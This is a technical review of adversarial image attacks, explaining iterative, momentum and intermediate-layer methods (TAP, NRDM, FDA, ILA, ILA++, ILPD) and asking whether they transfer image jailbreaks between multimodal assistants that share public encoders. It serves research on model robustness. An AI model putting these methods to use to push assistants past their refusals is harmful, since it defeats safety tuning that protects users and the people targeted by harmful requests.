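# Intermediate-layer adversarial attacks and the transfer of image jailbreaks between multimodal assistants

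## Background: adversarial images, transfer, and how an assistant reads a picture

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They searched for the small pixel changes that most increased a network's error, and these made the network mislabel photographs that looked unchanged. The same changes could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model that was not used to compute it. Transfer makes adversarial images a practical concern because an attacker with no access to a company's system can prepare an image on a freely available model and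 hope that it also works on the company's.

Most attacks on classifiers aim to change the final answer. An intermediate-layer attack, or feature-level attack, also changes only the pixels, but it aims to disturb the network's intermediate computations. Its proponents argue that the resulting images fool unseen classifiers more often. Assistants that answer questions about pictures usually contain a network much like those classifiers. They are also vulnerable to a more serious failure, the image jailbreak, in which an image makes an assistant comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Does attacking intermediate layers make image jailbreaks work on unseen assistants?

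### The vocabulary of attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image on a surrogate model and then tries it on a target model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and gradients, and black-box otherwise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks further into those where the attacker can query the target and see its scores or labels, and transfer attacks, where the attacker does not use the target until the image is finished.

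The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that ImageNet, the usual test collection, has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted success there may only mean that the model mistook one breed of sled dog for another. Targeted attacks also transfer less readily, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023).

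The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion of success, and even for classifiers the criterion varies. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial image that the target model mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack. Gu and colleagues consider only the images that fooled the surrogate and calculate the share of those that also fool the target. The two rates are close when an attack nearly always works on the surrogate, but can differ widely when it does not.

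### The iterative gradient-sign attack

An output-level attack computes its objective from the model's final output. The standard one grew out of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Let x be the image, y its correct class and J(x, y) the loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss.

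Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times with a smaller stride α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

The attacker starts from the clean image, computes the gradient at the current version, and moves each pixel value up or down by α, whichever raises the loss. Any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the permitted brightness range, is moved back to the nearest limit, and the process repeats. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and kept ε to 16 levels or fewer in most of their experiments, a change that people perceive as slight noise, if at all. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that class falls. The resulting image is not guaranteed to fool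 even the surrogate.

The repeated attack nearly always fools the surrogate, but it does badly on other models, often worse than the single step. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed untargeted attacks on the classifier Inception-v3 and tried them on its successor, Inception-v4. The single step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Repeating the step raised the first rate to 100% but lowered the second to 22.8%. They argue that the single step assumes the loss is linear, which is too crude over a large budget, while the repeated attack greedily climbs to a local peak that exists only in the surrogate. They compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data.

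Their remedy is momentum. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients, each scaled to a common size, and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. When μ is zero, the method is the same as the plain iterative attack. In the same Inception test, adding momentum more than doubled the success rate on the target model, to 48.8%.

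Wang and colleagues reran all three versions on 1,000 images. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and ran the iterative versions for ten steps. The figures are the percentages of adversarial images that each model mislabelled.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
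| Iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Like the surrogate, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT and Swin are transformers, which process it as a set of patches. Even with momentum, images that defeat ResNet-50 almost every time defeat ViT only about one time in seven, which leaves plenty of room for a better attack. The table also shows that momentum alone adds 21 percentage points on VGG-16, so beating only the plain iterative version is fairly weak evidence for a feature-level attack.

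### What a layer's features are

A classifier processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and outputs another, called its features or activations for that image. Layers near the image tend to register edges and patches of colour, later ones register textures and parts of objects, and the last layers hold the evidence for each class. Szegedy and colleagues found that single units in the high layers carry no clearer meaning than random combinations of units. The information seems to lie in the list as a whole, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. An attacker can then measure the distance between the points for the original and altered images at any chosen layer.

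An intermediate-layer attack can keep the procedure above, including its gradient signs, clipping and momentum, and replace only the objective J. The new objective is computed at a layer before the output, and the gradient runs from that layer back to the pixels without passing through the later layers. Attackers hope that classifiers of different designs have more in common in their middle layers than in their last few, which would make a disturbance there less specific to the surrogate.

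### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model answers in text to images and text. LLaVA, an open model that Haotian Liu and colleagues presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has the plainest design. It consists of three parts in a row:

$$Z = g(X), \qquad H = W \cdot Z$$

The vision encoder g turns the image X into feature vectors Z. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The projector W, a single matrix in the first version of LLaVA, converts those features into vectors H of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model processes these "visual tokens" along with the user's question and writes a reply. An encoder that cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 produces 256 such tokens.

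Training an assistant mostly leaves its encoder unchanged. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that LLaVA's developers first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on pictures with captions. Later stages updated the projector and part of the language model. The finished assistant therefore contains the same public encoder that anyone can download and use as a surrogate. The encoder also keeps its old weaknesses. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that adversarial images made for ordinary classifiers can also fool the encoders of multimodal models.

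Researchers call this design adapter-based because the projector adapts one finished network to another. The main alternative is early fusion, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as mapping every kind of input into one shared space from the outset and processing everything in a single transformer, with no separate encoder. Chameleon, from 2024, is an example. An and colleagues place models such as Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 between the two designs, since these keep an encoder but tie it more closely to the language model. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026), however, applies "early fusion" to models that have a dedicated encoder and "native fusion" to those that combine the inputs directly. An and colleagues' definition is more useful for questions of transfer because it depends on whether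 a model has a separate encoder for an attacker to copy.

Most current models have an image encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that developers usually still start with a pretrained encoder, though they now often update it along with the rest of the model. Kimi K3's developers instead trained its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some other recent models have no encoder and feed patches of pixels straight into the language model. Brown and colleagues trained each type on the same data with equal total computation. Models without an encoder did worse at answering questions about images, even after the researchers added an encoder's worth of parameters to the language model. However, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. If developers act on that second result, fewer assistants will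 share a public encoder, and attackers will have to use surrogates that resemble the target less. This is an inference, since the study did not test attacks.

### Safety tuning and two kinds of failure

A developer turns a vision-language model into an assistant by tuning it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests it would once have answered. The tuning typically uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. It changes the model's weights but need not add a new component. Jain and colleagues observe that the protection against harmful requests is commonly strongest for text, which is one reason to suspect that images could get around it.

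An adversarial image can therefore make an assistant fail in two different ways. In a misreading attack, invisible changes to the pixels make the assistant misdescribe the image. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a dog and asks what it shows, and the assistant describes an aeroplane. The answer is wrong, but the assistant had no reason to refuse the question. In an image jailbreak, the adversarial image makes the assistant comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user asks for an insulting message to send to a classmate. The assistant declines when an ordinary photograph accompanies the request, but writes the message when an adversarial version of the photograph does. It might still describe the photograph correctly if asked.

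Jain and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks on "integrity" and attacks on safety. Of the 65 studies whose results they tabulate, 20 concern integrity and 21 concern safety. They add that attackers often disturb perception as a means to a jailbreak, so the two groups overlap in method, but they differ in what counts as success. Corrupting the encoder's features may be enough to make an assistant misread a picture, because the language model will describe whatever those features indicate. A jailbreak must also overcome a refusal, which depends largely on the language model. Two assistants with the same encoder can have very different language models and safety tuning, so a high success rate for misreading is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

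### Other attacks called "feature-level"

The literature also uses the name "feature-level" for other kinds of attack. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) use "feature" to mean something a person can see and describe. They alter the internal numbers of an image generator, not those of the classifier under attack, until the generator produces a patch that misleads the classifier. One patch, which contained coloured circles, made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The researchers guessed that the network associated a bee plus coloured balls with a fly, and tested this by pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence.

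Casper and colleagues wanted to find faults in what a network has learned, and they present the pasting experiments as a proof of concept. Their illustrations show the six of 50 source images on which pasting worked best. They also printed the ten strongest of 100 patches and photographed them beside everyday objects such as a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the attacker's chosen class was 0.31, with wide variation. The patches are visible, and they are limited in how much of the picture they may cover, not in how much they may change its brightness. Their success is therefore not evidence for or against the transfer of invisible, feature-directed perturbations.

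In a representation-space attack, the attacker instead adds a perturbation directly to a model's activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, write a network as w · φ(x), where φ(x) stands for its features and w for the final step applied to them. Changing the pixels by δ gives w · φ(x + δ), whereas changing the activations by δ gives w · (φ(x) + δ) and leaves the input unchanged. The paper proves for a simple case that changes to the activations seldom carry over to another network. Intermediate-layer attacks count as pixel changes, because the attacker delivers an ordinary image and the target computes its own features from it.

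In an adapter-based assistant, the language model receives text as items from a fixed vocabulary, but it receives an image as a sequence of continuous vectors from the projector. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that an image in effect perturbs the language model's activations, and they offer this as the reason two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks from one vision-language model to another.

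## Attacks that enlarge the change in a middle layer

The most direct way to disturb a middle layer is to push its features as far as possible from their values on the clean image. Unlike attacks that steer towards a chosen class or weight features by importance, this requires neither a target class nor a judgement about which features matter. Researchers developed a series of such attacks on image classifiers between 2018 and 2023, and much of the work concerned whether a large feature change is enough or whether its direction also matters. The results come from the inventors' own tests, which used the classifiers and rival attacks of the time, so they are best read as history.

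Let F_l(x) be the features that layer l of the surrogate computes for the clean image x, and let x′ be the altered image. The feature change is F_l(x′) − F_l(x). Some papers report a target's accuracy on adversarial images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Others report the attack success rate, which here means the share of images that the target mislabels.

### Distance without direction

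In 2018 Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the usual classification loss J and added two terms to it. Their attack, TAP, maximises

$$J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\lVert T(F_l(x)) - T(F_l(x')) \right\rVert_2 + \eta \sum_i \left| R_i(x' - x) \right|$$

while keeping every pixel within the budget. The λ term adds up the distances between clean and altered features over many layers. The function T takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, so that a few very large activations do not dominate. Zhou and colleagues argue that the gradient of J shrinks on its way back through a deep network, while a distance measured partway has a shorter route to the pixels. The η term rewards smoothness. R_i averages the perturbation over a three-by-three block around pixel i, and the average is large only if neighbouring pixels move the same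 way. Convolutional filters tend to wash out fine noise, so a smoother perturbation should survive in more networks.

"Transferable Adversarial Perturbations" tested its attack, TAP, on 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Inception-v4 still classified 67.7% of the images correctly after the plain iterative attack, 47.3% after the momentum attack and 22.1% after TAP. The smoothing term alone cannot explain this gain, because without the distance term it was slightly less effective against Inception-v4 than the plain attack.

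TAP's advantage depended heavily on the surrogate. When the adversarial images were made on Inception-ResNet-v2, TAP and the momentum attack both reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 33.2%. When they were made on VGG-16, TAP reduced it to 28.1%, but the plain iterative attack reduced it further, to 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues note that VGG-16 has few layers and that its loss gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of more complex networks. If this explains the result, TAP mainly corrects a weakness of deep surrogates, and its success provides little evidence about whether networks share their middle features.

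Later that year Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, dropped everything except the distance, and measured it at a single layer of VGG-16:

$$\max_{x'} \left\lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x) \right\rVert_2$$

They call this the neural representation distortion method (NRDM). It starts by adding random noise, because at the clean image the distance is zero and there is no gradient to follow. The objective contains no label, so the method can also attack systems that perform tasks other than classification. For example, attack images computed with VGG-16 reduced the mean average precision of RetinaNet, which finds and names objects in photographs, from 53.8% to 5.2%. Mean average precision is a standard score for that task.

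In tests on classifiers, with attack images made on VGG-16 and a budget of 16/255, Inception-v3 kept 69.4% accuracy after the plain iterative attack, 16.9% after the momentum attack and 5.1% after NRDM. NRDM ran for 100 steps and the other attacks for ten, but running the others longer did not make them stronger. Naseer and colleagues found that Inception and ResNet surrogates did not allow enough distortion for NRDM to work. NRDM was also weaker than the momentum attack against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial images, which kept 54.2% accuracy after NRDM and 42.5% after the momentum attack.

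Naseer and colleagues report 69.4% accuracy under the plain attack, far above the 24.2% in Zhou and colleagues' earlier paper. Zhou and colleagues also ran a plain iterative attack from VGG-16 to Inception-v3, at the same budget and on images from the same 2017 competition. The number of steps, the step size or the software may account for the difference. Naseer and colleagues list their 69.4% next to 23.9% for TAP, which is the figure from Zhou and colleagues' paper. TAP therefore appears to lower accuracy by 45 percentage points more than the plain attack, but Zhou and colleagues, who invented TAP, measured a difference of 0.3 points.

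### Erasing the evidence for the original class

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, started from a different objection to output-level attacks, that they make the classifier give a wrong label but leave most of the picture's content in its features. When they reconstructed pictures from the features of adversarial images, the results still looked much like the original photographs.

Their Feature Disruptive Attack tries to remove that information. At each position in a layer, the network holds activations from many filters. The attacker takes their average for the clean image and sorts them into a strong set S above the average and a weak set W below it. High activations probably support the current prediction, so the attack lowers the strong set and raises the weak one at every layer:

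$$\max_{x'} \sum_l \left( \log \left\lVert F_l(x')_{W} \right\rVert_2 - \log \left\lVert F_l(x')_{S} \right\rVert_2 \right)$$

The main tests were white-box, with a budget of 4/255. The attack changed the label of 99.0% of images on the large classifier PNASNet, compared with 92.6% for an iterative output-level attack. On VGG-16 it changed 97.8%, compared with 99.9% for the output-level attack. However, it pushed the original class further down the classifier's ranking. On ResNet-152 the original class fell to an average rank of 380 among the 1,000 classes, compared with 247 after the output-level attack.

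Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked Show-and-Tell, a program that captions photographs. Its developers had started with a public Inception-v3 network and trained it for another two million steps. The attackers used only the public version as their surrogate, with a budget of 8/255. Show-and-Tell's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 103.2 to 48.0 under the iterative output-level attack and to 4.9 under their own attack. Replacing the photograph with pure noise gave a score of 2.8. The result is evidence about misreading rather than jailbreaks, since a captioner has no refusals to overcome. It also does not show transfer to an independently trained network, because Show-and-Tell's network was developed from the surrogate.

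### Keeping a direction that already works

A distance objective rewards any large change, including one that does little to mislead the classifier. The Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, takes its direction from an attack that already works. It comes from Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, and has three steps:

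1. Run a baseline attack, such as the plain iterative one, on the surrogate for ten steps. Call the result x₁.
2. Pick a layer l and record the feature change d = F_l(x₁) − F_l(x).
3. Go back to the clean image and take ten new gradient-sign steps within the same budget, this time maximising the dot product of the new feature change with d:

$$\max_{x'} \; \left(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\right) \cdot d$$

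The dot product equals the length of d times the projection of the new change onto d. Since d stays fixed, the attacker is making that projection as long as possible.

Huang and colleagues assume that d is a useful hint for fooling other networks, because the baseline attack transfers far better than random noise does. They do not expect it to be the ideal direction, so straying a little from it is worthwhile if the change becomes larger. The budget limits how large the change can be in the pixels, but the features in a middle layer can move much further without the picture looking any different.

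Suppose a layer has just two features and the baseline attack gave d = (3, 1). A new change of (5, 0) has length 5, and its dot product with d is 5 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 15. A change of (0, 7) has length 7 but a dot product of only 7. A pure distance objective ranks (0, 7) higher because it is longer, while ILA ranks (5, 0) higher because most of its length lies along d. A change can rank higher under ILA without pointing exactly along d. The change (3.9, 1.3) does point exactly along d, but its dot product is 13, so ILA still ranks (5, 0) above it.

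A variant makes the trade between size and direction explicit. It had appeared a year earlier, when Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, first described ILA. Writing Δ for the new feature change, the attacker maximises

$$\alpha \, \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\lVert d \rVert_2} + \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \, \lVert d \rVert_2}$$

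The left-hand term is the size of the new change relative to d. The right-hand term is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the example, (5, 0) scores 1.58 for size and 0.95 for direction, and (0, 7) scores 2.21 and 0.32. The totals are equal when α is 1. A smaller α favours (5, 0) and a larger one favours (0, 7). With the best α for each target, the variant lowered accuracy by only about one point more than the plain projection. The best α differed from model to model, so an attacker who cannot see the target has no sure way to find it.

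Huang and colleagues tested mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of just under 4/255. Each baseline attack ran either for 20 steps alone or for ten steps followed by ten of ILA. The figures are the percentages of adversarial images that each target model still classified correctly.

| Attack | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
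| Iterative | 44.4 | 45.8 | 58.6 |
| Iterative, then ILA | 27.5 | 27.7 | 35.8 |
| Momentum | 33.8 | 35.1 | 45.1 |
| Momentum, then ILA | 30.6 | 30.4 | 37.7 |

ILA improved on the plain iterative attack by 17 to 23 points, but on the momentum attack by only 3 to 7. Momentum can evidently provide much of the benefit that ILA adds to the plain attack.

On ImageNet, the researchers used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 5,000 images and a budget of about 15/255. Refining TAP with ILA lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3%, and refining DI²-FGSM lowered it from 50.2% to 26.7%. DI²-FGSM is an output-level attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient so that the perturbation depends less on fine details of the surrogate. The researchers had to rebuild TAP because its code was not available.

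### Picking the layer without seeing the target

ILA works much better at some layers than at others. In the 2018 tests with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA reduced SENet-18's accuracy to 27.4% at the best layer and to between 34.7% and 42.6% at earlier layers. At the last two layers, accuracy was about 43%, hardly an improvement on the baseline attack. Huang and colleagues reasoned that the attacker should use the last layer whose features other networks still share.

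An attacker cannot test which layer transfers best without the targets, but can choose one using the surrogate. The attacker runs ILA separately on each layer. For each resulting image, the attacker divides the size of the feature change at every layer of the surrogate by the size of the baseline attack's change there. The ratio usually peaks at the layer that ILA attacked, but the peak vanishes for very late layers. The attacker then uses the latest layer that still produces a peak. For ResNet-18, that is the end of the third of its four main stages.

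In the 2019 results, with the plain iterative attack as the baseline, the rule found the best layer for three of the four surrogates. For GoogLeNet, the layer it selected gave results within 1.3 points of accuracy of the best layer's. The researchers had noticed the pattern in these same four networks, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than a correct prediction on new networks would have been. Later work used the same procedure with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 as surrogates.

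Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by two effects that favour later layers and one that eventually works against them. At later layers, d points closer to a direction that fools many networks at once, and the rest of the network is closer to linear, which suits an objective based on projection. But in the final layers, the surrogate is more linear than the class boundary that different networks roughly share, and the attack starts to exploit the surrogate's peculiarities.

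They tested parts of this account. When they took the direction d from a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, ILA improved a lot at early layers and little at late ones, as expected if the plain attack's direction is poor at early layers. They also added three layers to the end of ResNet-18, and ILA weakened less towards the end of the network when those layers were nonlinear. These experiments are diagnostic, since an attacker who could already fool every target would not need ILA.

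### Learning the direction from every step

ILA uses the last image from the baseline attack and throws away all the intermediate ones. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, put the others to use in a successor that became known as ILA++. At each step t of the baseline attack, they record the feature change d_t and the surrogate's loss J_t. They then look for weights w that predict the loss from the feature change:

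$$\min_w \sum_t \left(w \cdot d_t - J_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

This is ridge regression, in which λ sets the penalty on large weights. The fitted weights w estimate how much the loss rises as each feature moves. The attacker then maximises the dot product of the new feature change with w instead of with d.

When λ is very large, w points in the direction of the sum of the changes d_t, each multiplied by its loss. Suppose the baseline attack passed through (1, 2) with a loss of 1 and ended at (3, 1) with a loss of 4. The new guide is 1 × (1, 2) + 4 × (3, 1) = (13, 6), which gives the second feature slightly more relative weight than (3, 1) does. If the attacker counts only the final step, the method becomes ILA. Li and colleagues found that an infinite λ gave an average success rate of 79.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.6% for the best finite value. They used the infinite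 value afterwards, so in practice the regression amounts to a weighted sum.

Both ILA and ILA++ transferred best when the baseline attack that guides them ran for about ten steps, and worse when it ran for 100. The later steps seem to fit the surrogate too closely.

A follow-up with more experiments came from Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten other convolutional networks as targets, they report these average success rates on ImageNet, in per cent:

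| Budget | Iterative | Iterative, then ILA | Iterative, then ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| 8/255 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| 16/255 | 48.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from ILA, and ILA++ adds one to three points. How much ILA++ adds also depends on the baseline attack. In the 2020 experiments, at a budget of 0.03 (roughly 8/255), ILA++ beat ILA by 4.0 points when both refined the plain iterative attack and by 1.3 points when both refined TAP.

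Guo and colleagues also tested whether size and direction both matter. They first rescaled the feature change to a fixed length inside the objective, so that the attacker gained nothing from making it larger. At 8/255, the average success rate fell from 63.4% to below the plain iterative attack's 27.5%. Next they kept the reward for size but learned w from random changes to the image. The resulting feature changes were longer on average than the plain attack's (about 2,078 against 1,921), but the success rate was at most 21.3%. A larger feature change can therefore transfer worse, which is good evidence against measuring an attack's strength by size alone.

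### Merging the two stages

ILA and ILA++ both fix a direction and then enlarge the change. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) identified a problem with this order in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. The final feature change drifts away from the guide, as (5, 0) did from (3, 1) in the example, because a longer change can have a larger dot product with the guide even if its direction is slightly off. In a trial with VGG-19 networks, the cosine between ILA's change and its guide was about 0.90. Changes that pointed exactly along the guide raised the target's loss more, despite being smaller.

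Simply forbidding the drift would not solve the problem. The guide comes from the baseline attack, and no image within the pixel budget may produce a much larger change in exactly that direction. Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay, or ILPD, therefore searches for the direction and the size together. Let G be the layers of the surrogate after layer l. The attacker maximises

$$J\left(G\left(F_l(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\right)\right),\, y\right)$$

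The calculation divides the feature change by γ before passing it to the later layers, and the attacker looks for an image that raises the loss despite this. Suppose γ is 10 and the altered image moves the features by (30, 10). The later layers receive the clean features plus (3, 1). If the loss is high, (3, 1) is already a harmful change, and the finished image produces a change ten times as large in the same direction. When γ is 1, the method is the ordinary iterative attack.

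ILPD stretches the usual definition of an intermediate-layer attack because its loss comes from the final output. It differs from other attacks by shrinking the change in a middle layer. It does this only while the attacker computes gradients, and the target receives an ordinary image, so ILPD is not a representation-space attack.

Li and colleagues offer a second explanation of why ILPD transfers. As an iterative attack continues, the surrogate becomes much more wrong about the image than other networks are, and its gradients no longer approximate theirs well. ILPD shrinks the feature change, which makes the surrogate's prediction less extreme. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, ILPD kept the gradients of surrogate and target better aligned than the plain attack did, especially after the first 20 steps. At step 100, its success rate was 4.0 points higher.

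The main comparison on ImageNet used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 5,000 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 13 target models, four of them transformers. The CIFAR-10 comparison used VGG-19 as the surrogate, a budget of 4/255 and seven target models. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ImageNet average | ViT only (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 22.36 | 4.42 | 48.62 |
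| Momentum | 28.57 | 6.74 | 50.48 |
| DI²-FGSM | 46.88 | 12.82 | 53.48 |
| ILA++ | 46.99 | 13.76 | 58.94 |
| ILPD | 57.06 | 20.42 | 62.82 |

ILPD's reported gains of 10.07 points on ImageNet and 3.88 on CIFAR-10 are over ILA++, the best competing attack. Transfer remained very uneven. ILPD fooled VGG-19 88.1% of the time, but the four transformers only 20% to 27%. It also gained little against some classifiers trained on adversarial images to resist attacks. Against one such ResNet-50, it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the plain iterative attack.

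Part of the ten-point lead may come from tuning. Li and colleagues tuned γ for each dataset, using 10 for ImageNet, but ran the competing methods with their published settings. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the lead, since any of the first eleven positions in ResNet-50, including the very first layer, gave more than 53%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from finding the last layer that networks share, and it suggests that the shrinking itself accounts for much of the benefit.

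### What a weak baseline hides

Random transformations, like momentum, improve on the plain iterative attack while still using an objective defined on the model's output. In Li and colleagues' table, ILA++'s gain depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, it gains 24.6 points over the iterative attack but only 0.1 over DI²-FGSM, an output-level attack that uses random transformations. On CIFAR-10, it leads DI²-FGSM by 5.5 points, so the near-tie on ImageNet does not show that output-level attacks do as well in general.

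Gains reported in different papers cannot be added together or ranked. With a budget of 8/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ILA++ fooled its targets an average of 63.4% of the time in tests by Guo and colleagues, but 47.0% in tests by Li and colleagues a year later. The later targets included the four transformers, which ILA++ fooled only 12% to 17% of the time. Differences of this size are larger than the gap between most of the methods, so independent reruns under equal conditions are better evidence than the inventors' tables.

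A fairer test keeps a strong output-level attack fixed and adds the middle-layer objective to it, as Li and colleagues did with ILPD. Against ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, DI²-FGSM succeeded 29.8% of the time alone and 53.4% with ILPD added. ILPD evidently contributes something that random transformations do not, at least when the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and ILPD's inventors choose the settings.

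## Attacks that aim at chosen features or a chosen class

ILA takes its direction from an attack already run on the surrogate, but an attacker can also choose the direction in advance. For a targeted attack, the attacker can pick a class and move the image's features towards values typical of it. The attacker can also estimate how strongly each feature supports the correct label and suppress the features that support it most, which causes a misclassification but doesn't determine the new label.

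The papers on targeted attacks report an error rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the target model mislabels in any way, and a targeted success rate, which is the share that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below ran on ImageNet classifiers for ten steps with a budget of 16/255, and the researchers who devised each attack also tested it.

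### Copying the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two photographs, a source x and a guide x_g. They altered the source so that a network's features for it came as close as possible to its features for the guide:

$$\min_{x'} \left\lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x_g) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The attack could change each pixel value by at most 10/255, and its objective contains no class label. But when the researchers matched the guide's features at a late layer of CaffeNet, the network gave the guide's label to 95% of the images made from 100 random source-guide pairs, and never gave the source's label. Pictures reconstructed from the late layers also resembled the guide, whereas Ganeshan and colleagues could still recover much of the original photograph after an output-level attack.

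The resemblance to the guide transferred poorly to other networks. On average, they misclassified 54% of the images, but they usually did not give them the guide's label. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised the method so that the attacker can match any feature vector, not only one taken from a guide image.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used feature matching for a transfer attack. Their Activation Attack also minimises the distance to a guide image's features, but uses the momentum procedure. For each source image, they picked a random class and searched a small library of images in that class. They used the image whose features were furthest from the source's as the guide.

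The first tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 18/255, with ResNet-50 as the target model. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the Activation Attack had a targeted success rate of 75.1%, compared with 42.5% for the momentum attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the rates were 55.6% and 37.7%. The DenseNet result provides little evidence about middle layers, however, because the attack worked best at the last layer before the output, according to the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2019).

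On ImageNet the targeted advantage almost disappeared. Attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 reached the chosen class 2.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the momentum attack, although they raised the error rate to 80.6% from the momentum attack's 47.8%. The attack evidently moved images out of their own class in both networks, but not into the same new class. Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet separated the classes well, so moving an image towards a single target image may not move it towards the target's class. They suggested aiming at the centre of several images instead.

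### Modelling a whole class

Their next attack learned what a class looks like at a given layer. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, kept the surrogate fixed and trained small auxiliary classifiers on its features. Each one handles a single layer l and a single class c, and estimates the probability p_{l,c}(x) that the features of image x at that layer come from a picture of that class. The attacker then maximises

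$$p_{l,c}(x') + \eta \, \frac{\left\lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x) \right\rVert_2}{\left\lVert F_l(x) \right\rVert_2}$$

The left-hand term rewards features typical of the chosen class, and the right-hand term rewards distance from the clean features. The researchers called this the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA). Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack has the same initials but is a different method.

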